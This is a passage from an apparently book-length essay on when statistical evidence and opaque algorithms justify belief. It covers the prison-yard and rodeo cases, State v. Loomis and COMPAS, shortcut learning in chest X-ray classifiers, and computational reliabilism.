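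Judith Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence must have an appropriate causal connection with what the defendant did. The witness's statement that John climbed the fence has one, because she saw him do it, whereas the count includes no information that came from watching John. Thomson's view fits most people's reactions, but Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, repeats an objection that several philosophers have raised. If Jones joined the attack, the footage shows 99 attackers rather than 98 partly because he didn't stay by the wall. His guilt would then be one of the causes of the statistic. Thomson could answer that this connection isn't appropriate, but she would then have to say what makes a connection appropriate.

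In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggested that the missing property is *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not hold it if it were false. If Jones had stayed by the wall, a witness would most probably not have reported seeing him hit the guard, but a court that relied on the footage would have seen 98 attackers instead of 99 and convicted him anyway. The three compare this to a lottery. People hesitate to say they know their ticket lost when all they have to go on is the tiny chance of winning. They will say so once they have read the winning number in the newspaper, even if a misprint is just as unlikely as a win, because the newspaper would most probably have printed their number if the ticket had won.

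The sensitivity test gives an odd result in the rodeo case. On Cohen's own figures, 499 of the 1,000 spectators paid. If John had paid too, the probability that he hadn't would have been exactly 50 per cent, and the organisers would have lost. The court's belief that he didn't pay is therefore sensitive. If only 300 people had paid, it wouldn't be, because one more payment wouldn't have changed the verdict. Yet the case against John is surely no better with 499 payers than with 300. A more careful definition could probably exclude this result, but as it stands, sensitivity doesn't quite capture what people want from evidence.

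Another objection applies to both theories. Suppose the witness is mistaken and John paid. He never climbed the fence, so his climbing it can't have caused her testimony, and she gave that testimony even though it was false. Her evidence therefore fails both tests, but the court can't know that. Schmidt and colleagues, following the philosopher Martin Smith, object that a court could apply these tests only if it already knew whether the defendant did it. Enoch and his co-authors answer that the evidence need only be sensitive when the claim is true. This seems fair, because a court can know how witnesses usually arrive at their testimony without having settled whether this one is right.

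Enoch, Spectre and Fisher think courts should care about sensitivity mainly because of deterrence, not for its own sake. If courts convict on footage like this, a prisoner in the yard can expect a conviction whether or not he joins in, so the threat of punishment gives him no reason to stay by the wall. Chiao replies that people also obey the law for moral and social reasons, and that the effect will be small wherever few of them expect to end up in court. This reply weakens the deterrence argument but doesn't refute it. But the deterrence argument is about policy, and convicting Jones would seem wrong even if no other prisoner ever heard about it.

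Smith's own proposal, published in 2018, is *normic support*. Evidence normically supports a claim if the evidence existing while the claim is false would need more explanation than both being true. Suppose a clear video shows Jones hitting the guard, but he turns out to be innocent. There must be some explanation, perhaps that he has a double or that someone tampered with the recording. But if the only evidence is that 99 of the 100 attacked, and Jones turns out to be the man by the wall, no special explanation is needed, because one of the 100 had to be innocent. The same goes for John if he turns out to have paid. Schmidt and colleagues prefer this account because it gives the same answer whether or not the evidence is misleading.

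DNA evidence poses a difficulty for Smith's account. In 2012 police in California arrested Martell Chubbs for a 1977 murder after his profile in a database matched DNA from the scene. According to Schmidt and colleagues, nothing else connected him to the crime. A program called TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidental match with an unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues assume that the killer was one of about 800,000 Black men in California at the time, each equally likely to be guilty before the DNA is considered. Multiplying odds of 1 to 800,000 by 1.62 quintillion gives odds of about two trillion to one that the DNA was Chubbs's. Yet if someone else happened to have the same profile, that would only be an extraordinary coincidence, with no fault in the evidence to explain. On Smith's account, the match therefore looks like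 a bare statistic, and Smith himself is pessimistic about convicting on such evidence.

Schmidt and colleagues defend it by arguing that the best explanation of the match is that Chubbs left the DNA, because this traces both profiles to one man, whereas the alternative requires a second man and a huge coincidence. They say that whatever best explains the evidence also has normic support. But a laboratory had earlier put the chance of a random match at 1 in 10,000. On that figure, about 80 other men in the assumed population would match too, and the probability that the DNA was Chubbs's would be little more than 1 per cent. The explanation that he left it would be just as simple as before, and would be a bad one only because the coincidence is no longer so improbable, so how good the explanation is seems to depend largely on the probabilities.

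### Deciding on probability

Legal probabilists hold, roughly, that a high enough probability is all a court needs. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan have defended a version of this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* notes that examples like the rodeo are a key challenge for it. On this view, people's reactions to the prison yard are misleading, or come from something other than the quality of the evidence.

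Chiao gives several reasons to distrust those reactions, though he doesn't claim that probability always suffices. Courts can rely on witnesses only because people are generally good at recognising and remembering faces, which is itself a statistical generalisation. An innocent man convicted on a mistaken witness's word loses as many years as one convicted on a statistic. And if the state tried all 100 prisoners, convicting them would produce 99 correct verdicts and one wrong one, while acquitting them would produce one correct verdict and 99 wrong ones. Even someone who thinks it better that ten guilty people go free than that one innocent person suffer would have to prefer the convictions.

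He also suggests that the prison yard is troubling mainly because the court seems to make no effort to find the innocent man. If 9,900 other people lived in the town and any of them might have been involved, the rule "guilty if in the yard" would catch all 99 attackers and clear 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people. The rule seems bad only because the story starts after everyone else has been ruled out. But Chiao concedes that a rule gets no credit for clearing people whom nobody suspected. Among the people the court has to tell apart, the rule is 99 per cent accurate but clears nobody, so it cannot distinguish the guilty from the innocent. A witness who is right 70 per cent of the time has some ability to do so. That seems the best reason for treating the two differently, although it doesn't show that the witness is enough for a conviction.

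Refusing to act on statistics can also be unjust. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross draws on lawsuits over pharmaceutical and industrial negligence in which someone in a group clearly harmed the victim but no evidence shows who. He argues that leaving the victim without compensation can be a serious wrong. Courts have sometimes agreed and imposed liability on statistical grounds in such cases.

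Requiring individual proof can also protect the kind of hidden influence that the parole researchers were looking for. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man on death row in Georgia presented an analysis showing that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than people who killed Black victims. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four. It did not dispute the figures, but held that he had not shown that any official had discriminated against *him*. As Chiao points out, the prosecutor and jury might have thought his crime horrific enough to warrant a death sentence. But if an influence shows up only across hundreds of decisions, hardly anyone can prove that it affected their own case.

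The prison yard case therefore supports a narrower conclusion than a ban on statistics in court. The state isn't justified in punishing someone just because guilt is highly probable, if its evidence would look the same against an innocent person.

### State v. Loomis

In February 2013, someone fired a shotgun at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin, and police soon spotted and chased Eric Loomis's car. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit further crimes.

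COMPAS uses the offender's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under earlier supervision, and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

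Loomis appealed. In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the judges considered three complaints:

- He couldn't check whether the scores were accurate, because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret.
- The scores described how a group of similar people had behaved, and he had a right to a sentence based on his own case.
- The program took his sex into account.

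The judges unanimously upheld the sentence. On secrecy, they pointed out that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, including how many times police had arrested him (12), and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. On sex, they reasoned that a tool that ignored it would misjudge both men and women, and that Loomis hadn't shown that his sex influenced his sentence. They took the complaint about group data more seriously. According to the company's own guide, risk assessment predicts the behaviour of groups. A young, unemployed man who was first arrested early in life and had broken the terms of his supervision could get a medium or high score for violence without ever having been violent. The judges said there would have been a constitutional problem if a score like that had decided the sentence.

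They therefore allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting the terms of supervision, or assessing whether someone could live safely in the community. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores has to carry five warnings:

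1. The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
2. The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately class minority offenders as high-risk.
4. COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
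5. The company designed it to help prison and probation staff with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. If the only alternative to probation is prison, a judge who uses a score to rule out probation as unsafe is also using it to help decide on prison. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the limits by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. But a score that could never change a sentence would be pointless, and if it changes the outcome of a close case, the judge has relied on it.

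The decision also relies heavily on the sentencing judge's later statement that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the scores. He may have been right, since Loomis had a long record. But like the parole judges, he could have been influenced without noticing, so his statement, though sincere, is weak evidence that the scores made no difference. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin required supporting reasons for the sentence, but it had little means of finding out whether those reasons had actually determined it.

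Secrecy and group data are separate problems. Chesterman (2020), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes systems that are opaque because someone owns them from systems that are opaque because nobody can explain how they work. As far as anyone outside the company could tell, COMPAS was the first kind, and a court order could have revealed how it worked. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court, having refused to let the company submit a brief, repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She also cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests did as well as COMPAS. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that officials who act on predictions they can't explain fail to respect the people affected, even if the predictions are accurate,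 though they allow that the benefits may sometimes be worth it. Publishing the formula would have met this objection, but the scores would still have been based on how other people had behaved.

### A witness's report or a base rate?

Schmidt and colleagues think that COMPAS supplies only bare statistics, or base rates, which are how often something occurs in a group. If an offender with a high score never commits another crime, this needs no explanation, since some people with high scores don't. They contrast this with a mother who knows that her son has for years been taking harder drugs and getting into more trouble. If he suddenly stopped, people would look for a reason, such as a religious conversion or a new relationship. They conclude that her testimony could support a severe sentence in a way that the score cannot.

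The contrast is less sharp than they suggest. The mother also relies on a generalisation about what happens to people who go downhill like this, and she may never have tested it. Chiao makes a similar point about bail. A judge who notes that a defendant has no steady job, uses drugs and behaves badly in court is relying on generalisations about how such people behave, just as an algorithm does, but researchers have checked the algorithm's. The mother does have more information about her son, though someone could put part of it into a program.

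*Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) offers a better reason for treating trials and risk assessments differently. Suppose that people with criminal records commit 80 per cent of an area's burglaries but make up 1 per cent of its population. Learning that a suspect has a record then seems to multiply the odds of his guilt by 80. If the odds were even before, he is now about 99 per cent likely to be guilty. Di Bello and colleagues object that the 80 per cent describes burglaries in general. People who pick locks in rich neighbourhoods by day may be quite different from other burglars, so nobody knows the figure for this burglary. The record may show that he is the sort of person who commits burglaries without showing that he committed this one.

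They go too far in concluding that such evidence has no established value at trial. A detective who knows nothing unusual about a burglary would be sensible to start with known burglars. But almost any further detail about the crime could change the figure, which is a good reason not to convict on it. Di Bello and colleagues also explain why people object less to such evidence at a bail hearing, where the judge wants to know how likely the defendant is to commit any offence at all. A base rate is the natural place to start for that question.

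COMPAS is therefore better suited to some of the purposes the Wisconsin judges allowed than to others. An accurate record of similar people is useful to a judge deciding how closely to supervise someone. Schmidt and colleagues put the program's accuracy at only about 65 per cent, so Loomis's case doesn't test what a court should do with a program that is, say, 99 per cent accurate. Using the score to lengthen a sentence is harder to defend even if it is accurate, because the offender serves extra time partly for what others did. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen argues that nobody should bear such a burden for belonging to a high-risk group. Loomis's 12 arrests were at least part of his own record, unlike his sex, but he could no longer change either.

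This does not show that every trained model supplies only base rates. Chiao classes all machine learning as statistical because it assesses each case by comparing it with many earlier ones. But a human witness does this too, having learned to recognise people by seeing thousands of faces. Suppose the rodeo's organisers buy two programs, each trained on earlier events, and 95 per cent of the people each program flags are gatecrashers. One analyses video of the fence and flags people who climb over it. The other flags spectators whose age, address and spending habits resemble those of past gatecrashers. If John had paid and come in through the gate, the first program would most probably not have flagged him, and a mistake would need an explanation, such as a blurred picture. The second would have flagged him anyway, and nobody would be surprised to learn that he had paid.

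The first program's output resembles a witness's report because it depends on what John did, whereas the second's resembles a base rate because it depends only on what people like him tend to do. Engineers could have trained both programs in the same way, and if a system is opaque, the organisers may not be able to tell which kind they have bought. The network that analyses the video may have learned to flag the kind of jacket that gatecrashers usually wore. If gatecrashers in the test videos wore it too, the network's record would look just as good.

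## X-ray systems that read the wrong signal: when is a test record enough?

Networks that read X-rays have done very well in tests partly by recognising which hospital had taken the picture. This is the same kind of mistake as a program makes when it flags jackets instead of people climbing a fence. Researchers have studied these mistakes closely, so medical systems are a good case for asking how much a record of correct answers can justify.

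### How a classifier learns

Engineers train a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The labels usually come from radiologists' written reports, and software often extracts them because reading a hundred thousand reports by hand would take too long. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) labelled 405 reports from one hospital by hand and trained a program to label the rest.

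The engineers then divide the images into three groups. They train the network on the largest, use a smaller one to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and keep the last for a final test. The network that Zech and colleagues trained had 6,963,081 adjustable numbers and had already learned to classify everyday photographs. For each X-ray, it gave a probability that the patient had pneumonia.

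As with the fruit classifier, the engineers supply only examples. Nobody states the rule or tells the network what pneumonia looks like, or even that it occurs in the lungs. Training strengthens any response that brings the outputs closer to the labels, whether to a cloudy patch in the lung or to a letter in the corner of the picture. The final test shows whether the network has merely memorised its training images, because it uses images that were not in the training set. But those images normally come from the same hospitals, so a misleading cue that helped in training will usually help in the test too.

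### An invented example

Suppose half the images come from hospital A, where 80 per cent of the patients are ill, and half from hospital B, where 10 per cent are. Each hospital's scanner prints its own marker in the corner. The network learns to read only the marker, so it classifies everyone from A as ill and everyone from B as healthy. The engineers later sell the network to a third hospital, which has the same scanner as A but the same proportion of ill patients as B.

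| Images | Patients who are ill | Network's answer | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 from hospital A | 80 | All ill | 80 |
| 100 from hospital B | 10 | All healthy | 90 |
| A and B together | 90 of 200 | – | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| 100 from the new hospital | 10 | All ill | 10 (10%) |

Testing the network on another million images from A and B would only measure its 85 per cent score more precisely. At the new hospital, a doctor who called every patient healthy without looking at any X-rays would be right nine times as often as the network. The marker is a hidden variable like the ones that may have influenced the parole judges, but it determines every answer the network gives.

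The engineers could have discovered the problem by looking at each hospital's results separately, since the network gives all the patients at A the same answer. Researchers usually measure performance by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen ill patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On A and B together, the marker-reading network has an AUC of about 0.85, because most of the ill patients come from A and most of the healthy ones from B. Within any single hospital, its AUC is 0.5.

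### Pneumonia and COVID-19

Zech and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1 per cent from each of the other two sources. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on new images.

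| Test images | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one, because telling the hospitals apart raised its score on the combined images. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the same images. The network had learned something about pneumonia, since it did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai, but the combined AUC of 0.931 made it look as if it had learned a lot more.

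Hospitals differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment in which they varied only how common pneumonia was at each. They put together sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but only 0.641 on those from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise. Even so, this is strong evidence that networks use differences between hospitals when they can, and perform worse elsewhere as a result.

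A separate network could identify Mount Sinai and NIH images correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. But most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem. Training on a single hospital wouldn't have solved it either. Pneumonia was more common on Mount Sinai's wards than in its emergency department. The two used different brands of portable scanner, and a network could tell their images apart every time. The emergency department's images were also stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the pictures.

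COVID-19 made this mistake very easy to make, because developers needed X-rays of infected patients quickly and often took them from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such systems to see what they had learned. They used 408 positive images from websites and figures in scientific papers, and negative images from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore separate the positive images from the negative ones perfectly. On X-rays from other sources, the systems lost half of their predictive performance.

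To find out why, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left–right markers, printed arrows and the edges of the image. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of positive images raised the network's estimate of how likely the patient was to have COVID-19, and one typical of negative images lowered it. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

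DeGrave and colleagues also warned that a test at another hospital can fail to reveal that a network relies on a misleading cue. Suppose that more men than women have the disease at both hospitals. A network that recognises men by their X-rays will do better than chance at both, without detecting any disease. The researchers showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. They inferred, without measuring it directly, that only a minority of their systems' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The marker experiment still leaves little doubt that the networks relied on features unrelated to the disease.

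### Asthma and the risk of dying

An earlier case is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on test records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that used medical records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that weights each fact about the patient.

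The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that their death rate was below average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that kept their death rate low.

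The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same thing. The researchers knew several ways to correct them for asthma but decided not to use the networks, because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because they received more care. They chose logistic regression instead, since they could change the weight it gave to asthma. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that was readable and more accurate on the records of 14,199 patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the team suspected a similar explanation.

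Here, the test result wasn't inflated. Asthma patients did die less often, and records from any other hospital that treated them the same way would have confirmed it. But the records showed who died with the care they received, and the hospital needed to know who would die if it sent them home. If using a system changes what happens to people, testing it on past records may not show how well it will work, however many hospitals the records come from.

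### Detecting race from scans

In the cases so far, people could see the cue once they knew where to look. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) describe networks that use a cue nobody has identified. They trained the networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. On chest X-rays, the networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from hospitals whose data was not used in training.

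The researchers ruled out several explanations. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and combining age, sex, disease and build gave about 0.65. The networks still did well when the researchers filtered the images until no anatomy was recognisable, and a ninth of the image was usually enough. Other scans may be different. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately, and apparently from other factors that differed between the groups.

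Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to detect race, so their results show that a network trained to detect pneumonia could use race, but not that it does. If doctors had missed an illness more often in one group, the labels would contain those errors, and a network might learn to call members of that group healthy. A radiologist checking the images would have no way to notice. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray systems wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients, though nobody has established that recognising race was the cause.

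### Do current systems still do this?

Newer systems have the same weakness. Many now build on *foundation models*, large networks that developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to particular tasks. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines shortcuts in a model trained on medical images and text. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats it as well established that medical networks take shortcuts, but notes that researchers don't yet know how this happens inside the networks. It tries to trace one shortcut to particular parts of a network. It is much less clear how often shortcuts cause wrong answers in the systems that hospitals use.

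A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses this difference and describes an experiment on a model that analyses tissue samples. The hospital a sample came from was easy to predict from the model's internal representation of the sample, with an AUC of 0.948. After a researcher altered the representation to hide the hospital, that figure fell to 0.579, but the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. So the model could detect disease almost as well with the hospital hidden. Removing such information isn't always wise, however, because hospitals may also differ in how ill their patients are, and a good diagnosis might take account of that.

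The simplest way to look for misleading cues is to test the system at other hospitals. Another is to change only the suspected cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a model that alters X-rays artificially for this purpose. Researchers can also inspect the data before training a network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses detectors that each look for one kind of cue, such as image sharpness. If a detector can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the cue is correlated with the label and a network could exploit it. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in a popular COVID-19 collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three compiled by medical professionals. A clean result rules out only the cues that researchers thought to look for.

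Collecting more images does not reliably fix the problem, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. This makes sense, because more images with the same misleading cue only give the network more chances to learn it.

### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilists defend trusting opaque systems much as a hatchery manager might defend trusting a chick sexer. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued for this view of computer simulations in 2018, holding that a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable simulation. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to algorithms in general. On Durán's definition, someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, and an algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. By this he means that it tends to do so in an appropriate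 range of cases, not just that it has done so up to now.

Nobody has to understand how the algorithm works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that trying to understand it often just moves the problem. Suppose engineers can't follow a network that detects skin cancer, so they write a second program that shows which features of a mole the network used. They now need a reason to believe that the second program describes the first correctly. If they can't follow the second program either, they need a third. There is evidence for this worry. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, cites a study in which explanation programs produced plausible-looking explanations for untrained networks.

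The argument works against explanations that nobody has checked, but DeGrave and colleagues checked their saliency maps by swapping the markers. It also doesn't apply to models that people can read without a second program to explain them, such as the one with the rule about asthma.

If insight isn't required, something else has to show that an algorithm is reliable. Durán and Formanek proposed four kinds of evidence: comparing the outputs with known solutions and experimental data, checking that results don't depend on quirks of the model, the track record of the methods used, and the knowledge of experts. Durán now groups such *reliability indicators* into three types:

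- **Technical performance** covers accuracy and error rates, how the developers collected their data, and how well the algorithm copes with data unlike those it learned from.
- **Scientific practice** covers whether the algorithm makes use of established concepts and theories, and whether people with the relevant expertise helped to build it.
- **Social construction of reliability** covers what happens when other people debate the algorithm, test it, try to replicate its results, and accept or reject them.

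Durán uses an example to show why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It was right about 95 per cent of the time on some 1,850 identity photographs. To show that this result was not due to chance, they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. Durán objects that the network is not connected to anything researchers know about crime, which depends on laws and social conditions, not on the distance between someone's eyes.

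He is right to reject the network, and the invented hospitals show why the test with random labels proves so little. If someone shuffled the labels of the patients at A and B, the marker would no longer predict the labels, and the accuracy of the marker-reading network would also fall to about 50 per cent. The test shows that the pictures contained something the network could detect, but not whether it was relevant to the question.

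### Would the indicators have caught the errors?

Measuring accuracy on held-out images from the same hospitals would not have exposed any of them. Since Durán counts tests on unfamiliar data among the technical indicators, a computational reliabilist can also demand a test at another hospital, which would have exposed both the pneumonia network and the COVID-19 ones. But the result depends on which hospital the testers choose. If the marker-reading network had been tested at a hospital with both A's marker and A's illness rate, it would have been right 80 per cent of the time and appeared to pass.

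All of these networks would have looked suspect on the scientific indicators, because a network trained only on images and labels contains hardly any medical theory. However, a network that had learned to recognise pneumonia perfectly would have looked just as suspect. The indicators are a good reason to test a system more thoroughly, but they can't show which systems are faulty.

The social indicators did work in the X-ray cases, since Zech, DeGrave and their colleagues found the errors through the kind of outside testing that Durán has in mind. But they did so after other researchers had already published impressive results. It is partly luck whether such criticism appears before a hospital buys the system, unless the hospital or a regulator insists on waiting for it.

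Durán discusses the asthma case and thinks the technical and scientific indicators were both present but weren't enough, because doctors assumed the system was predicting each patient's risk under the same standard of care. He seems too generous about the scientific indicators. Any lung specialist would have objected to the idea that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, if she had known the network had learned it. The researchers found this out because they had also trained a model they could read.

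They could have found out without one, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record, just as an engineer can change the age in a bail file. This test needs no insight into the weights, so it fits computational reliabilism, but someone has to think of asking about asthma. The later version of the data had only 46 facts about each patient, so an engineer could try changing each one in turn, though not every combination. An X-ray doesn't come with a list of facts to change, and in the case of race nobody knows what in the image to change.

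So Durán seems to be right that people can be justified in trusting a system they don't understand, but understanding it is often the best way to find out which tests it might fail. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, since they count transparency as one more indicator and even call it necessary, though not sufficient. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that their view doesn't require transparency.

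A test record is enough to justify believing a system's outputs if the test would probably have revealed the ways the system could plausibly go wrong. For an X-ray network, the test must include many images in which the likely misleading cues point the wrong way, such as images of healthy patients with hospital A's marker. The recorded outcome must also be the one doctors will care about once they act on the output, which it wasn't for the asthma patients. A large number of test cases can't make up for failing either requirement.

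Computational reliabilism has no rule for how much evidence of each type is enough, and Durán admits that he hasn't settled how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. This makes the theory too easy to defend, because whenever a system fails, a defender can point to a missing indicator. The theory is more useful as a list of things to check beforehand than as a test of whether someone was justified.

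### Changing patients and changing systems

Even a good test record can go out of date. Hatherley gives the example of a celebrity who reveals that she has a rare disease. Many more people then ask their doctors about it, and a system that learned from the earlier, smaller group of patients may do worse on the new ones. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, saw a drop in performance within one institution. Their COVID-19 network had an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays collected up to February 2021, but 0.67 on a second set that ran to January 2022.

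Durán answers that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. He mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommends cancer treatments, which had some success in the United States but often disagreed with local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. His answer is reasonable, but it means that each hospital must keep collecting its own evidence.

Developers often retrain a system on newer data as the patient population changes, but this causes a different problem. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters identical details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and receives different diagnoses. The newer answer isn't necessarily better, because an update can improve a system's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some patients. The doctor can't tell why the answer changed, a problem Hatherley calls *update opacity*. He also cites research in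 which people who had learned when to trust a system did much worse for a while after an update, because what they had learned no longer applied.

Doctors also change their minds, and they don't always tell their colleagues why. Hatherley replies that the colleagues can at least ask. The parole studies give some reason to be cautious about the answers, but a doctor who has read a new clinical trial can usually point to it, and others can read it.

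Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, respond by treating how an organisation handles updates as an indicator of reliability. Hospitals should record which version they are using, tell doctors what has changed, and keep monitoring the results. These steps are sensible, because a hatchery wouldn't judge a new chick sexer by her predecessor's record, and an updated network may differ from the old one just as much. But doctors would still have to learn again when to overrule the network.

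### When the doctor disagrees

A doctor sees no pneumonia on an X-ray, but the system gives a high probability of it. She can't find out what that figure is based on. Computational reliabilism suggests that she should defer to whichever of them is more reliable. Hatherley objects that we often don't know which of them that is, and that the answer can depend on which cases are counted, as it did for the chick sexer. Suppose the system reads 92 per cent of all X-rays correctly and the doctor 88 per cent, but for patients with a chest drain the figures are 60 and 85 per cent. If this patient has a drain, the doctor should trust her own judgement, but she can know that only if someone has measured accuracy for such patients separately.

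The example is realistic. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with tubes like this, and Zech and colleagues warned that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It would then miss the collapse in patients who had just arrived in the emergency department and didn't yet have a tube.

Ferrario and colleagues propose assessing the doctor and the system as a team. They look for *complementarity*, which means the team makes fewer errors than either the doctor or the system would alone. If the doctor would get 12 X-rays in 100 wrong and the system 8, a team that gets 5 wrong shows complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues treat a history of such results as an indicator that the team is reliable, which could give a patient a reason to accept its diagnosis.

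Ferrario and colleagues don't consider complementarity necessary or sufficient. No team can do better than a system that never makes a mistake, and a bad doctor with a bad system might do slightly better together than either would alone and still be dangerous. The gain may also not justify the extra work, for example if doctors have to spend twice as long on each patient. Complementarity is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which teams often did better than people alone but, on average, no better than the more accurate of the two partners. On prediction tasks, the teams did significantly worse than the more accurate partner.

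Measuring the team is still an improvement, because patients receive the team's decision, not the system's. But it doesn't tell the doctor what to do about the X-ray in front of her, because the team's score can't be calculated until the right answers are known. A good team score can also hide the network's reliance on the marker. Suppose doctors at hospital A accept the network's answer whenever they are unsure. They will usually be right, because most patients there are ill, and the team may well do better than either the doctors or the network alone. At the new hospital, the same habit would usually lead doctors to treat healthy people.

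Ferrario and colleagues also respond to the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who argues that a system's internal properties matter and that its failures are hard to diagnose from outside. They answer that access to a system's internals can be one indicator among others, and that monitoring will make failures detectable. But monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened. In the asthma case, researchers could read a model, so they found the danger before any patient was wrongly sent home.

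### Believing an output and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma hold that if a system passes every reasonable test, doctors may be justified in believing its results, but that this alone doesn't justify acting on them. They give the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. If the predicted risk is raised, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby might never become ill. Both groups accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, but they disagree about which risk is worse. A more accurate prediction would make the choice easier, but doctors would still have to weigh those risks.

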